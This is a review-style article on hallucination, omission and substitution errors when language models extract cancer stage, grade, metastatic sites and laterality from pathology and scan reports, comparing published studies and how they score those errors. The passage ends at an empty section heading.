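# Hallucination and omission when language models extract cancer stage, grade, metastatic sites and laterality from medical records

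## What stage, grade, spread and side mean, and how a language model extracts them

Hospitals record most of what they know about a patient's cancer as free text, in pathology reports, scan reports and clinic letters. Cancer registries, researchers and hospital software need the same facts as fixed fields, and for decades trained readers called abstractors have filled in those fields by hand from the records. Large language models, programs that generate text after training on very large amounts of it, now do part of this work, which is called extraction. Stage, grade, metastatic site and laterality are four of the fields that strongly influence cancer treatment. A short invented report shows what they are.

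> A. Left breast, mastectomy: invasive ductal carcinoma, 3.1 cm. Nottingham grade 2 (tubules 3, nuclei 2, mitoses 1; total 6).
> B. Left axillary lymph nodes: metastatic carcinoma in 2 of 14 nodes.
> C. Liver, needle biopsy: metastatic carcinoma, consistent with breast origin.
> D. Right breast, needle biopsy: fibroadenoma, benign.
> pT2 pN1a pM1.

From this a model should return:

| Field | Value |
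|---|---|
| Stage | T2 N1a M1, stage group IV |
| Grade | 2 |
| Metastatic site | Liver |
| Laterality | Left |

### The four facts

Stage is how far the cancer has spread. Most hospitals code it with the TNM system. In the American College of Surgeons' *Cancer Staging Systems*, T describes the original tumour, N the nearby lymph nodes and M distant spread, with M0 for none and M1 for some. An X in place of a number means nobody could assess that part. Doctors combine T, N and M into a stage group from 0 to IV, sometimes with subdivisions such as IIIA. In the invented report, the 3.1 cm tumour is T2, the two armpit nodes make it N1a, and the liver deposit makes it M1. The stage group isn't in the report, so a reader has to work it out. The criteria also differ by cancer, so T2 doesn't mean the same thing for a breast tumour as for a bowel tumour.

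The small "p" stands for pathological. A clinical stage is an estimate from examination, imaging and any biopsies before treatment, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Staging*; a pathological stage adds findings from the tissue the surgeon removed. One patient can properly have both, and the two can differ. Doctors may also stage what remains after chemotherapy or radiotherapy, or restage a cancer that returns, but under the convention in the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Staging*, a cancer keeps the stage it had at diagnosis even if it later spreads. A woman with stage II cancer in 2022 and bone metastases in 2026 still formally has a stage II cancer. A model that returns "IV" has reported how far the cancer has spread now, rather than the stage a registry records. Registries also use a coarser scale, summary stage, which runs from in situ through localized and regional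 to distant, the category for the invented case.

Grade is a separate measure of how abnormal the cells look under the microscope, which gives some idea of how fast the cancer will grow. The general scale in the National Cancer Institute's *Tumor Grade* goes from 1, close to normal, to 4, undifferentiated. Some cancers have their own scales. For breast cancer, Van Horn's *Nottingham Score for Breast Cancer* explains that the pathologist looks at how far the tumour still forms tubules, how abnormal the nuclei look and how many cells are dividing. Each feature gets 1 to 3 points, and these are added to give the score, as the patient guide *How to Read Your Breast Cancer Pathology Report* describes. A total of 6 or 7 is grade 2. The grade line in the invented report therefore contains five numbers, only one of which is the grade.

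In prostate cancer, the pathologist adds the grades of the two most common cell patterns to get a Gleason score, so 3+4 and 4+3 both make 7. Cancer Research UK's *Grade Groups for prostate cancer* puts 3+4 in Grade Group 2 and 4+3 in Grade Group 3, on the five-point scale that has replaced the older score. A field that holds only "Gleason 7" therefore doesn't show which of the two groups the cancer is in.

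A metastatic site is an organ or distant lymph node to which the cancer has spread. SEER's *Mets at Dx Data Items*, training material from the main US cancer statistics programme, lists six fields for spread at diagnosis: bone, brain, liver, lung, distant lymph nodes and any other site. The invented patient's liver is recorded as a metastatic site. The report also calls the armpit nodes "metastatic", but they are regional nodes, so they are recorded under N instead.

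For a cancer registry, laterality is the side on which the cancer began. NAACCR's *Data Standards and Data Dictionary*, the coding standard of the North American registries' association, restricts the field to the primary site. Code 1 means right, 2 means left, and other codes cover both sides, a midline tumour, an organ that has no pair, and a paired organ with no information about side. The invented patient's code is 2, and the benign biopsy on the right does not affect it. The AIHW, Australia's health statistics agency, collects side partly so that a second cancer in the other breast is not mistaken for the first. Some studies use "laterality" more loosely, for the side of any finding.

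### From record to field

Researchers used to train a separate model for each extraction task. *Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology* (Chen, Alnassar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies and found that 18 used BERT, an older kind of language model that researchers usually train further on labelled examples. Most newer systems instead give written instructions to a general-purpose model. The steps before and after the model runs are much the same across systems.

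The first step is to choose which documents the model will receive. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,939 patients at the University of North Carolina's health system, who had a median of 202 reports each. The team kept only five types of report, from 60 days before diagnosis to a year after it, which cut the median to 39. That still came to about 36,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) per patient. *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes* (Balaji, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) used only notes from within 30 days of diagnosis for its main group of patients. Where a note contained cancer keywords, the team kept only the sentences with those keywords. Such filtering is sensible, but it can remove a fact before the text reaches the model.

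Many records are scans, so the next step is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image into text. *Multi-Task LLM with LoRA Fine-Tuning for Automated Cancer Staging and Biomarker Extraction* (2026) describes a system that takes digital text directly from the file when it can and otherwise uses OCR. The system then splits each report by tumour site so that one tumour's values do not end up in another's fields. Even tiny OCR errors can matter. In *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, Wiest, Wolf and colleagues (2025) tested their open-source system, LLM-AIx, on 100 bowel cancer reports. The model correctly copied text that already contained OCR errors, which had turned "N1" into "N:" in one case and a node count of "I/IV" into "1/9" in another.

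The next step is to write the prompt and the field list. The LLM-AIx prompt explains T, N and M in a clause each and instructs the model to enter Tx, Nx or Mx where the report has no information, and to drop the "p" from "pT1". Dropping it simplifies scoring but loses the distinction between clinical and pathological stage. Fuchs and colleagues built their prompt from the NAACCR definitions and allowed codes, plus the coding rules in SEER's manual. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) based theirs on the College of American Pathologists' reporting protocols, which gave 192 fields across ten cancers.

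A language model produces its answer one token at a time. LLM-AIx and Digital Registrar both restrict the model to tokens that fit the field list. A grade field will therefore always contain a permitted grade, though it may not be the patient's. Fuchs and colleagues instead asked for a code with an explanation and checked the format afterwards. Some answers gave a code's definition rather than the code, and some fields came back empty. The stronger models tended to leave a field blank and explain that the information was insufficient, while the two weakest were more likely to guess.

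Finally, the information from several documents has to be combined into one answer per patient. Balaji and colleagues pooled each patient's notes before giving them to the model. LLM-AIx handles one document at a time, so its user has to merge the results. *VISTA Architect* (2026) describes a system for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists plan a patient's treatment. The system cuts the record into chunks of about 120,000 characters, extracts events from the chunks in parallel, joins them into a single timeline and links each event to its source. Each approach still needs a rule for conflicting documents. If a biopsy in March showed grade 3 and the surgical specimen in May showed grade 2, someone must have decided beforehand which grade to record.

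Cancer registries are the most obvious users of the extracted fields. Over 1.9 million new cancer cases need registration in the United States each year, according to *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* (2026), and Fuchs and colleagues estimate that each takes several hours. Researchers use the fields to assemble groups of patients. For example, *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* (2026) reports an attempt to sort patients by likely outcome, aided by metastatic sites that a model extracted from their notes. Balaji and colleagues also suggest trial screening, where a model could flag patients whose metastasis field is empty. They want the model to narrow what a person reviews and leave the decision to that person. Tumour board summaries and decision-support software bear more directly on a patient's care. A wrong grade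 in a tumour board summary is shown to the people choosing the treatment, whereas one wrong grade among 50,000 research records only slightly changes an average.

### Hallucination, omission and substitution

Suppose a model returns "liver, bone" as the metastatic sites in the invented report. "Bone" is a hallucination, an output value that the source text does not support. If the model leaves the field empty, that is an omission, because the liver is in the text but missing from the output. If it gives the laterality as "right", that is a substitution, a different value in place of the documented one. The model may have taken "right" from the benign biopsy.

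Studies differ in which errors they count as hallucinations. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of reports on stroke procedures, counts a wrong vessel side as a hallucination, and wrong sides made up 45% of the hallucinations it found. Its overall hallucination rate of 23–25% would presumably be much lower if it counted substitutions separately. The reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* counted inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately. *CuraView* (2026) treats conflicts with the record and wholly invented events as two types of hallucination, because a checker can catch a conflict by comparing it with the record but can only suspect an invention from the lack of evidence.

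There is also no agreed way to classify omission, so readers need to know what a study counted to interpret its hallucination rate. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes omission in a taxonomy of hallucinations. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* has one category for "neglect, distortion or fabrication of provided context", which would cover all three errors above. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reviewed 21 sources but did not pool their numbers, partly because their definitions differed.

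*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines hallucinated information as information that is neither present in the reference text nor entailed by it. "Stage IV" is not a hallucination by this definition, even though it appears nowhere in the invented report, because M1 entails stage IV in breast cancer.

If the invented report had no liver biopsy and ended in M0, T2 N1 M0 would be stage IIB on anatomy alone. But the full breast cancer system also uses grade and receptor status, and the report has no receptor results. Whether "IIB" is a justified inference therefore depends on whether the field is for the anatomic stage group or the full one. Prostate cancer has the same complication, since the American College of Surgeons lists PSA (a blood test) and Grade Group among the factors that decide its stage group. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models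 that read prescriptions, has a similar problem with a drug's active ingredient. The model has to infer the ingredient because the page does not state it, and the benchmark explicitly exempts that field from its definition of hallucination.

It is harder to decide whether a report supports M0 when it covers only the breast and the armpit nodes and gives no M category. The LLM-AIx prompt requires Mx in this case. The annotators who labelled scan reports for Balaji and colleagues marked a note negative when it contained no sign of metastasis, and also when the clinician only suspected one. Both rules are workable, but a report that doesn't mention metastasis is "unknown" under the first and "absent" under the second, so a model that follows the first will be marked wrong in a study that uses the second.

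### Scoring the output

Choices like these go into the reference standard, the set of answers a study uses to score the model. Fuchs and colleagues used the values that certified registrars had already entered. This is realistic and takes little extra work, but registries have gaps. Of the 1,260 lung cancer patients whom Balaji and colleagues first identified, 675 (54%) had a missing or unknown metastasis field. Expert readers can fill such gaps, but annotation is slow. In *CORAL*, Sushil, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) needed 88 hours of two cancer specialists' time to annotate 27 notes.

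For Digital Registrar, two pathologists labelled 893 reports and a third settled their disagreements. The pathologists started from the model's draft answers, which might have biased them towards the model, so they also labelled 196 of the reports without the drafts, and agreement barely changed. Expert answers can still be wrong. Wiest and colleagues found mistakes in their own reference standard, and correcting them raised overall accuracy from 87% to 88%.

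With a reference standard in hand, the usual scores are precision, recall and F1. Take 100 reports, 80 of which state a grade. A model returns 72 correct grades, 3 wrong ones and 4 invented ones, and misses 5. Precision is the share of returned values that are right, 72/79 or 0.91. Recall is the share of documented values that the model found, 72/80 or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 144/159 ≈ 0.91

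A hallucination lowers precision and an omission lowers recall. A substitution lowers both, because it puts a wrong value among the 79 and leaves one of the 80 unfound. Quite different mixtures of these errors can therefore produce the same score. In the table below, model A is the one just described, and B and C are invented for comparison.

| Model | Correct | Substitutions | Hallucinations | Omissions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
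|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| B | 72 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| C | 72 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Model B never invents a grade. Model C invents one for 7 of the 20 reports that have none.

Published scores also depend on how each study calculates them. Wiest and colleagues report 89% accuracy for T stage but an F1 of only 0.57, most likely because their F1 averages over the categories, so a rare T stage counts as much as a common one. Sushil and colleagues warn that exact matching treats "ER+" and "ER positive" as different answers. Fuchs and colleagues count malformed and empty responses as incorrect, so their scores mix omissions with wrong codes. Chow and colleagues separate the two by reporting coverage, the share of eligible fields for which the model returned anything, alongside accuracy. For model A, on the 80 reports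 that state a grade, coverage would be 75/80 and accuracy 72/80, which shows the 5 omissions and the 3 substitutions. The 4 hallucinations don't appear unless the study also counts how often the model filled a field that the record leaves blank, here 4 times out of 20.

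## Errors in stage and grade: comparisons with expert-read records

Most of the evidence on errors in stage and grade comes from retrospective studies, which compare a model's answers on existing records with those of an expert or registrar. The scores are often above 90%, but they depend a good deal on how the researchers handled empty fields and on whether the record states the stage or the model has to infer it.

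### Stage that the record gives

The largest of these studies comes from Truveta, a US company that pools records from many hospital systems. Abhyankay, Rao and colleagues (2026) describe its model, TLM-Oncology, in *Large language models to extract cancer staging data from clinical documentation*. They trained it on notes about bladder, cervical and bowel cancer, then tested it on those three and on breast and prostate cancer. The reference standard was 700 notes labelled by clinical terminologists. The strictest scoring counted a staging record as correct only if everything in it was right, including the type of stage, the time of the assessment and the diagnosis it belonged to. Precision by this measure ranged from 0.77 to 1.00 for the training cancers and from 0.83 to 1.00 for the other two. The model generally did better on pathology reports than on clinic notes and scan reports, and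 most of its errors were omissions.

Precision does not count omissions, so it makes a model that mostly leaves things out look better than it is. How much the omissions matter depends on the use. Truveta ran the model on 2.1 million notes and got 2.7 million staging records for 217,768 patients, more than 12 per patient, so a stage that the model misses in one note will often be found in another. A hospital that gives the model a single report has no other note to make up for a missed stage. Truveta (2026) has since extended the extraction to grade and metastasis in all solid tumours.

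Wiest and colleagues also tested the extraction of stage from 100 bowel cancer reports, where it was mostly written out. Llama 3.1 70B got 92% of N stages right but only 82% of M stages. The team reviewed the errors report by report and traced many to the reports themselves. One report contained the contradictory "M0 Mx", and the model returned M0. This is neither a hallucination nor an omission, because the text both supports and contradicts the value.

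Scanning caused worse errors, such as the OCR program reading "MA" as "M1" in one report. The team later repeated the test with the same language model but a different OCR program. Accuracy for M rose from 82% to 88%, which cut the M errors by a third, while accuracy for T and N stayed the same.

### Blank fields and X codes

Győrffy (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, reports a test of Qwen3-VL-32B on 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports from cancer surgery. The model's output was compared with values that clinical experts had already entered in a database by hand. It matched 95.6% of their T stages and 92.4% of their N stages. These figures cover only 937 reports for T and 485 for N, because they exclude patients for whom the experts had left that stage blank.

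The model proposed a value for 713 (62.8%) of the blank T stages. It must also have returned a T stage for nearly all of the other 937 reports, so more than two in five of its T stages were not scored. Győrffy presents the 713 values as data the system recovered, but warns that they are only candidates until someone confirms them.

"Recovered" may be the wrong word. The model recovered the T stage only if the report stated it and the expert skipped it. It may instead have inferred the stage from the tumour's size or depth, perhaps correctly, or hallucinated a stage when the report supports none. The model does seem to infer some values. It filled in the sex of all 64 patients for whom that field was blank, and Győrffy suggests that it may sometimes have used the patients' first names, which in Hungarian usually differ between men and women.

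The model filled only 10.3% of the blank N stages, but this doesn't show whether it inferred stages from the reports or invented them. If the surgeon removed no lymph nodes, the report has no N stage to copy and no node count to infer one from. Some of the blanks were probably correct. The reports included tumours of the central nervous system, which have no T category, so any T stage the model gave them would be invented. Reading even 100 of the 713 reports would answer most of this question.

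Missing values can also inflate a score. Jo, Noh and Joo (2025), in *Large Language Model and Knowledge Graph-Driven AJCC Staging of Prostate Cancer*, ran Mistral Small 3.2 on 150 pathology reports from prostate removals. The model scored 100% for M stage, but only three patients in that dataset had an M stage in their reports, so almost all of its correct answers were "not mentioned".

Accuracy for M fell to 69% on a second set, which consisted of 88 reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research collection. The model was right in 61 reports, and 61 reports gave no M stage, so it may have missed nearly all the M stages that were given. Eleven of the M stages given were "pMx", for which the model returned "not mentioned", though a doctor would learn much the same from either answer.

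The staging program that used the model's output treated a missing M as M0, on the grounds that surgeons remove the prostate when the cancer is still localized, but it couldn't assign a stage to a patient with pMx. Of the 16 patients whose stage should have been "unknown", 11 got a definite stage, most likely these same 11.

In *Large Language Model-Based Automated Tumor, Node, Metastasis Staging and Resectability Assessment* (2025), Fujisawa, Kurokawa and colleagues dealt with missing information more directly. They gave 101 Japanese CT reports on pancreatic cancer to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it for the TNM stage and for any information that staging required but the report lacked. The reference standard was a radiologist's reading of the same reports, so the researchers could mark an answer of "not stated" right or wrong.

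### Stage that the model has to work out

Scan reports on lymphoma often list the affected nodes and organs without giving a stage. In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Structured Lymphoma Progression Reports from Cross-sectional Imaging*, Prucker, Bressem and colleagues (2025) tested whether two models could supply the stage. The prompt included the rules of the Lugano system, which assigns lymphoma a stage from I to IV according to where the disease is. The team ran each model three times on the German reports of 65 patients, for 195 outputs per model. Two radiology residents checked the outputs against the reports, and a senior radiologist helped settle their disagreements. Llama 3.3 70B got the stage right 60% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 85%.

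Prucker and colleagues also separated over-staging, a stage higher than the correct one, from under-staging:

| Share of outputs | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Over-staged | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Under-staged | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Confused related categories, such as II and IIE | 1.5% | 2.1% |

These rates don't match the accuracy figures. An accuracy of 60% means about 78 wrong stages in 195 outputs, but the errors in the table add up to only 14. For Llama 4 Scout, the accuracy figure implies about 29 errors, but the table has 9. Llama 3.3's tendency to stage too high is therefore more believable than the exact rates.

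Both models also had to list the affected sites, and their only errors were omissions. Missing a site would normally make the stage too low, so the models probably over-staged after reading the reports, when they applied the staging rules.

Kayaalp, Bölek and Yaşar's *Confirmation of Large Language Models in Head and Neck Cancer Staging* (2025) tested three chatbots on the researchers' summaries of examinations, scans and pathology for 202 patients in Ankara, so a person had already done most of the reading. The researchers pasted in each summary and asked only, "What is the TNM stage?" Two oncologists had set the reference stage. GPT-4o's answer matched theirs for 85.6% of patients, Grok 3's for 75.2% and DeepSeek V3's for 67.3%. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.78 for T and 0.86 for N. All three chatbots scored 100% for M, but every patient was M0, so always answering "M0" would have given the same score.

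The oncologists used the pathological stage for the 40% of patients who had definitive surgery and the clinical stage for everyone else. The prompt didn't mention this rule, so a chatbot that gave the correct clinical stage for a surgical patient would be marked wrong if the pathological stage was different. This was probably not the main cause of error, because Kayaalp and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between the two groups. But they didn't sort the errors by type, so they can't say how many arose this way.

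Studies that use only pathology reports from surgery largely avoid confusing clinical and pathological stage, because most of the stages in those reports are pathological. A full patient record usually contains both. Of the studies here, only Abhyankay and colleagues required the answer to include the type of stage.

### Grade

*A comparative study of zero-shot inference with large language models* (Sushil, Zack and colleagues, 2024) was one of the earlier tests of grade extraction. Medical students and oncology fellows labelled 769 breast pathology reports, 100 of which served as the test set. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.83 across 13 fields, including grade, compared with 0.75 for the best model trained on the labelled reports and 0.53 for GPT-3.5.

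When a report gave no overall grade, GPT-4 sometimes returned the grade of the nuclei alone. It also had difficulty telling "unknown" from "no lymph nodes involved". If a model reads "unknown" as "none", unexamined nodes appear free of cancer.

Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data*, found a similar error in 579 German reports from prostate removals. In pathologists' shorthand, pN1 means cancer in the lymph nodes and Pn1 means cancer around the nerves. Where a report contained Pn1 and gave no N stage, the models often returned pN1. GPT-4 produced its nuclear grades in much the same way, by filling an empty field with a real finding that belonged elsewhere. Both errors are hallucinations because the report doesn't support the value in that field, but a reader who checks the report for the value will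 find something very similar.

A doctoral student supervised by a pathologist extracted the reference answers for these reports. On English translations, GPT-4 got 98% of all fields right and Llama 3 70B got 97%. The smaller Llama 3 8B got 91%, while Llama 2 70B, released nine months before Llama 3, got 59%. The Llama 3 models were least accurate on Grade Group. When Grothey and colleagues compressed Llama 3 8B to run on a laptop by reducing its numerical precision, its accuracy fell from 91% to 69%. Wiest and colleagues saw no comparable loss when they compressed the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

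Grothey and colleagues also tested directly for invented values by giving the models ten benign reports, for which "Not mentioned" was the correct answer to all 11 questions. GPT-4 invented nothing, while Llama 3 70B invented a value in 2% of its responses and Llama 3 8B in 6%. The sample was small, and benign reports are an easy test because they contain little that a model could mistake for a grade or an N stage. The false pN1 values came from cancer reports in which one field was missing, and such reports are probably more common in practice.

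Jo and colleagues reused part of this German dataset, so their results are not fully independent. Mistral Small 3.2 got the Grade Group right in 94% of those reports and in 95% of the American ones. Its accuracy on the two main Gleason patterns was about 99% in both sets, which is odd because the patterns determine the group. In one report, the pathologist had marked the correct group with an X in a table. The model extracted the patterns correctly as 3 and 4 but returned Grade Group 3 instead of 2.

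That error is a substitution and should lower precision, yet Jo and colleagues report a precision of 1.000 for Grade Group. They appear to have used the same unusual counting method as Grothey and colleagues, who treat a wrong value as a false negative if it is one of the permitted categories. Under the usual method, a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.94 would mean that all nine Grade Group errors were omissions.

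*Extracting Breast Cancer Phenotypes from Clinical Notes* (Faiz, Shehzad and colleagues, 2026) used 150 notes written by cancer doctors and labelled by a panel of five physicians. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Field | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stage group | 124 | 117 |
| TNM | 123 | 107 |
| Grade and performance status | 140 | 115 |

Performance status rates how well a patient manages daily life. The researchers scored it together with grade, so the 140 doesn't show how often the grade itself was right. They also tested an older system that looks up terms in a medical vocabulary. It failed to respond for 27 notes but got the stage right in 121 of the other 123, a better rate than either language model achieved.

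Faiz and colleagues count a wrong value as a hallucination whether or not the note contains a correct one. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 75 of Llama's 104 errors across the study's five fields were hallucinations in this broad sense and 29 were omissions. Most of the Truveta model's errors were omissions. This difference may be because the Truveta model was trained specifically in staging, whereas Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were small general models working from a prompt and one example, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

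The Stanford project *AI for Automatic Synoptic Reporting* used 615 lung cancer reports that included a standard form completed by the pathologist. The team removed the form and had gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout fill it in from the rest of the report. All three models struggled with staging and with the group of questions that includes grade.

This is hard to turn into an error rate. No pathologist checked that the rest of the report contained the answers, so a model may have lost marks for missing information that was recorded only in the form. The team also scored answers by how close their meaning was to the originals. "Grade 2" and "grade 3" are very similar phrases, so a wrong grade could score well.

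Much newer models seem to make few substitutions. For *One state, many questions* (2026), gpt-6-luna extracted 17 fields from 8,138 reports in The Cancer Genome Atlas, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated the extraction on 320 of them. Their kappa for grade was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Across all the fields compared, the two models gave conflicting values in 8 of 1,100 pairs of answers. In the other disagreements, one model gave a value and the other gave none.

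This comparison had no expert reader, so if both models made the same mistake, it would count as agreement. It still suggests that the harder problem for current models is deciding whether a field should have a value at all, as with Győrffy's 713 T stages.

### Reports with several specimens

A prostate biopsy usually consists of several thin cores of tissue, and their grades can differ: one might be 3+3 and another 4+3. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study of AI and prostate scans, has a language model return the highest Gleason score from any core. The model may return a Grade Group only if the report gives one. Otherwise it leaves the field empty, and a separate program works out the group from the Gleason score.

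The highest-score rule is clear, but it makes the answer depend on a single core. A model that misses the 4+3 core will return 3+3, a score that also appears in the report. The scorer will record a substitution, although the cause was an omission.

In the breast pathology study, Sushil and colleagues told annotators to find the "worst" specimen before labelling each report. The annotators sometimes disagreed about which specimen was worst, and GPT-4's errors also often came from reports with multiple samples. Grothey and colleagues had a related problem because 239 of their 340 patients had more than one report, so they took each value from the latest report that contained it.

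Other studies used data that mostly avoided this difficulty. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025) aimed to exclude breast cancer reports with more than one specimen. One remained among the 83 reports included, and the researchers dropped an answer because it was unclear which specimen the question referred to. In Győrffy's study, each report covered a single tumour. None of these studies gives a separate score for reports whose specimens differ in grade, so the published accuracy figures are little guide to how well models handle such reports.

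### The age of the models and the meaning of a disagreement

Most of these results come from models that are now well out of date.

| Study | Models and release dates |
|---|---|
| Sushil and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Grothey and colleagues | Llama 2 (July 2023), GPT-4 preview version (November 2023), Llama 3 (April 2024), Qwen2.5 7B (September 2024) |
| Faiz and colleagues | Mistral 7B v0.2 (December 2023), Llama 3 8B (April 2024) |
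| Wiest and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) |
| Kayaalp and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2024), DeepSeek V3 (December 2024), Grok 3 (February 2025) |
| Prucker and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) |
| *AI for Automatic Synoptic Reporting* | Llama 4 Scout (April 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025), gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) |
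| Jo and colleagues | Mistral Small 3.2 (June 2025) |
| Győrffy | Qwen3-VL-32B (October 2025) |
| Abhyankay and colleagues | TLM-Oncology (published July 2026) |
| *One state, many questions* | gpt-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) |

The improvement from Llama 2 to Llama 3 shows how quickly an error rate can go out of date. Rates measured in 2023 and 2024 are probably higher than those of the best models of late 2026, though hospitals that keep patient data on their own machines may still run small or compressed models.

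A retrospective comparison measures how often a model's answers differ from the reference standard, which can itself be wrong. It can't show harm to patients, because nobody chose a treatment based on the extracted values. Accuracy also weights every error equally. Answering "not mentioned" for pMx counts as one error, and so does returning pN1 for a patient whose report has only Pn1, although the second error records a lymph node metastasis that no pathologist reported.

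## Errors in metastatic sites and laterality: comparisons with expert-read records

Stage and grade often appear in a report as a code that a model can copy. A metastatic site or a side links a finding to a place, and the words that make up the link may stand far apart. Even a single sentence can hold several possible links, as in this invented line from a scan report:

> The known cancer in the right lung is unchanged, but there is a new metastasis in the left adrenal gland.

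A registry records the side of the primary tumour, so the correct laterality is "right". The metastatic site is the adrenal gland. If a model returns "left" as the laterality or "lung" as the metastatic site, it has taken a word from the sentence that describes something else. Real records are harder because the scan report may mention only "the known lesion", and the letter that identifies it as the primary tumour may be months older.

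Identifying which organs have tumours seems to be the easier part. In *Large-Scale Multi-Cancer Detection by Learning Segmentation from Reports*, Qwen 3 30B was 98.3% accurate at deciding whether a report described a tumour in a given organ, but the test did not separate primary tumours from metastases.

### Metastases in lung cancer records

The most detailed evidence comes from Emory University, where Balaji and colleagues compared three models on the records of 579 patients with non-small cell lung cancer. The records contained 24,887 notes of 69 types, from scan reports to nursing notes. The reference standard was the hospital's cancer registry, and a patient counted as positive for metastasis if the registry recorded spread to any site.

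GatorTron, a small BERT-type model, needed training on 463 of the 579 patients. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma, and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B used only a prompt. The scores for all three models come from the remaining 116 patients (115 for brain metastases), a fifth of the total.

| Model | Any metastasis: precision | Recall | F1 | Brain metastasis: precision | Recall | F1 |
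|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The margins of error overlap, so the models' ranking is uncertain, especially for brain metastases. The error counts imply that only 14 of the test patients had them.

An F1 of 0.80 is low compared with many of the scores for stage and grade, but much of the shortfall was not due to the model. Balaji and colleagues rechecked the notes for every error that the best and worst models had made on any metastasis.

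| Cause of the disagreement | MedGemma | GatorTron |
|---|---|---|
| Registry label wrong | 9 | 4 |
| Statement missing from the notes | 6 | 3 |
| Ambiguous text | 6 | 10 |
| Plain model error | 2 | 13 |
| Total | 23 | 30 |

In the nine cases in the first row, the notes clearly described metastatic cancer but the registry recorded none. If MedGemma was right about all nine, its accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. This correction can only favour the model, because the team reread only the cases where the model and the registry disagreed. A patient for whom both were wrong still counts as a success.

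In the six cases with missing text, the model never received the relevant statement, so these are not omissions by the model. The statement may have been in a note from another hospital or from outside the 60-day window. The team's keyword filter, which cut the average patient's text by 71%, might also have removed it.

GatorTron's errors were different, because 13 of its 30 were plain mistakes on patients that both larger models got right. Faulty registry labels may have lowered GatorTron's score in two ways, because it was trained on them before the team scored it against them.

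Balaji and colleagues also tested the models on 644 scan reports from 22 patients in two older clinical trials. Two abstractors had labelled the reports by hand, and an oncologist had settled disagreements. MedGemma's F1 rose to 0.93 and its precision to 0.97. The better reference standard probably explains some of the improvement, but the material was also easier, because it contained only scan reports and reports on the same patient tend to repeat phrases. The models' near-perfect scores per patient mean little, because all 22 patients had metastases.

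### Hedged wording

Radiologists often can't tell from a scan whether a spot is a metastasis, so they express that uncertainty in their reports. "Brain metastasis cannot be ruled out" includes an organ and the word "metastasis" but leaves open whether the patient has one. The Emory abstractors labelled suspicions as negative but counted liver lesions "consistent with metastatic spread" as positive.

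The prompt for MedGemma and Llama allowed only "yes" or "no", not "uncertain". Of MedGemma's six errors on ambiguous text, four were false positives. The team also used MedGemma to fill gaps in the registry for 675 patients, and it classified 302 of them as positive. The team checked ten of the positives and ten of the negatives by hand. All ten negatives were right, but two of the positives came from notes that only raised a suspicion. At that rate, about 60 of the 302 would be false, but ten patients are far too few for a reliable estimate.

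Models also differ in how they treat doubtful findings, as Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026), in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, found at the University Hospital Basel. They gave 300 German scan reports to five open models and asked whether each relevant part of the body contained a metastasis. Two people had independently answered the same questions, and a senior oncologist decided where they differed. The reference standard had 193 metastatic sites and 2,441 sites without metastasis. The published percentages imply roughly these counts for two of the models:

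| Model | Sites found | Sites missed | Sites wrongly reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 144 | 49 | 15 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 179 | 14 | 98 | 95.7% |

The two accuracies differ by less than two points, but gpt-oss-120b missed a quarter of the metastatic sites, and more than a third of the sites Llama reported were false. The human coders found about 91% of the sites, and 87% of those they reported were correct. An abstractor who checked every site the models reported would catch Llama's 98 false ones but none of the 49 that gpt-oss-120b missed.

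Most of the errors concerned the lungs and lymph nodes, where a small nodule or a slightly enlarged node may be harmless. The human coders also made most of their errors there, which Passweg and colleagues attributed to vaguer language in the reports. Two senior oncologists then reviewed the 64 sites on which gpt-oss-120b and the reference standard disagreed, without knowing the source of each answer. They upheld the reference standard, which two readers and an adjudicator had produced, for 48 sites and overturned it for 16. Those 16 were a quarter of the disputed sites but only a small fraction of the 2,634 answers.

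### Rare sites and false positives

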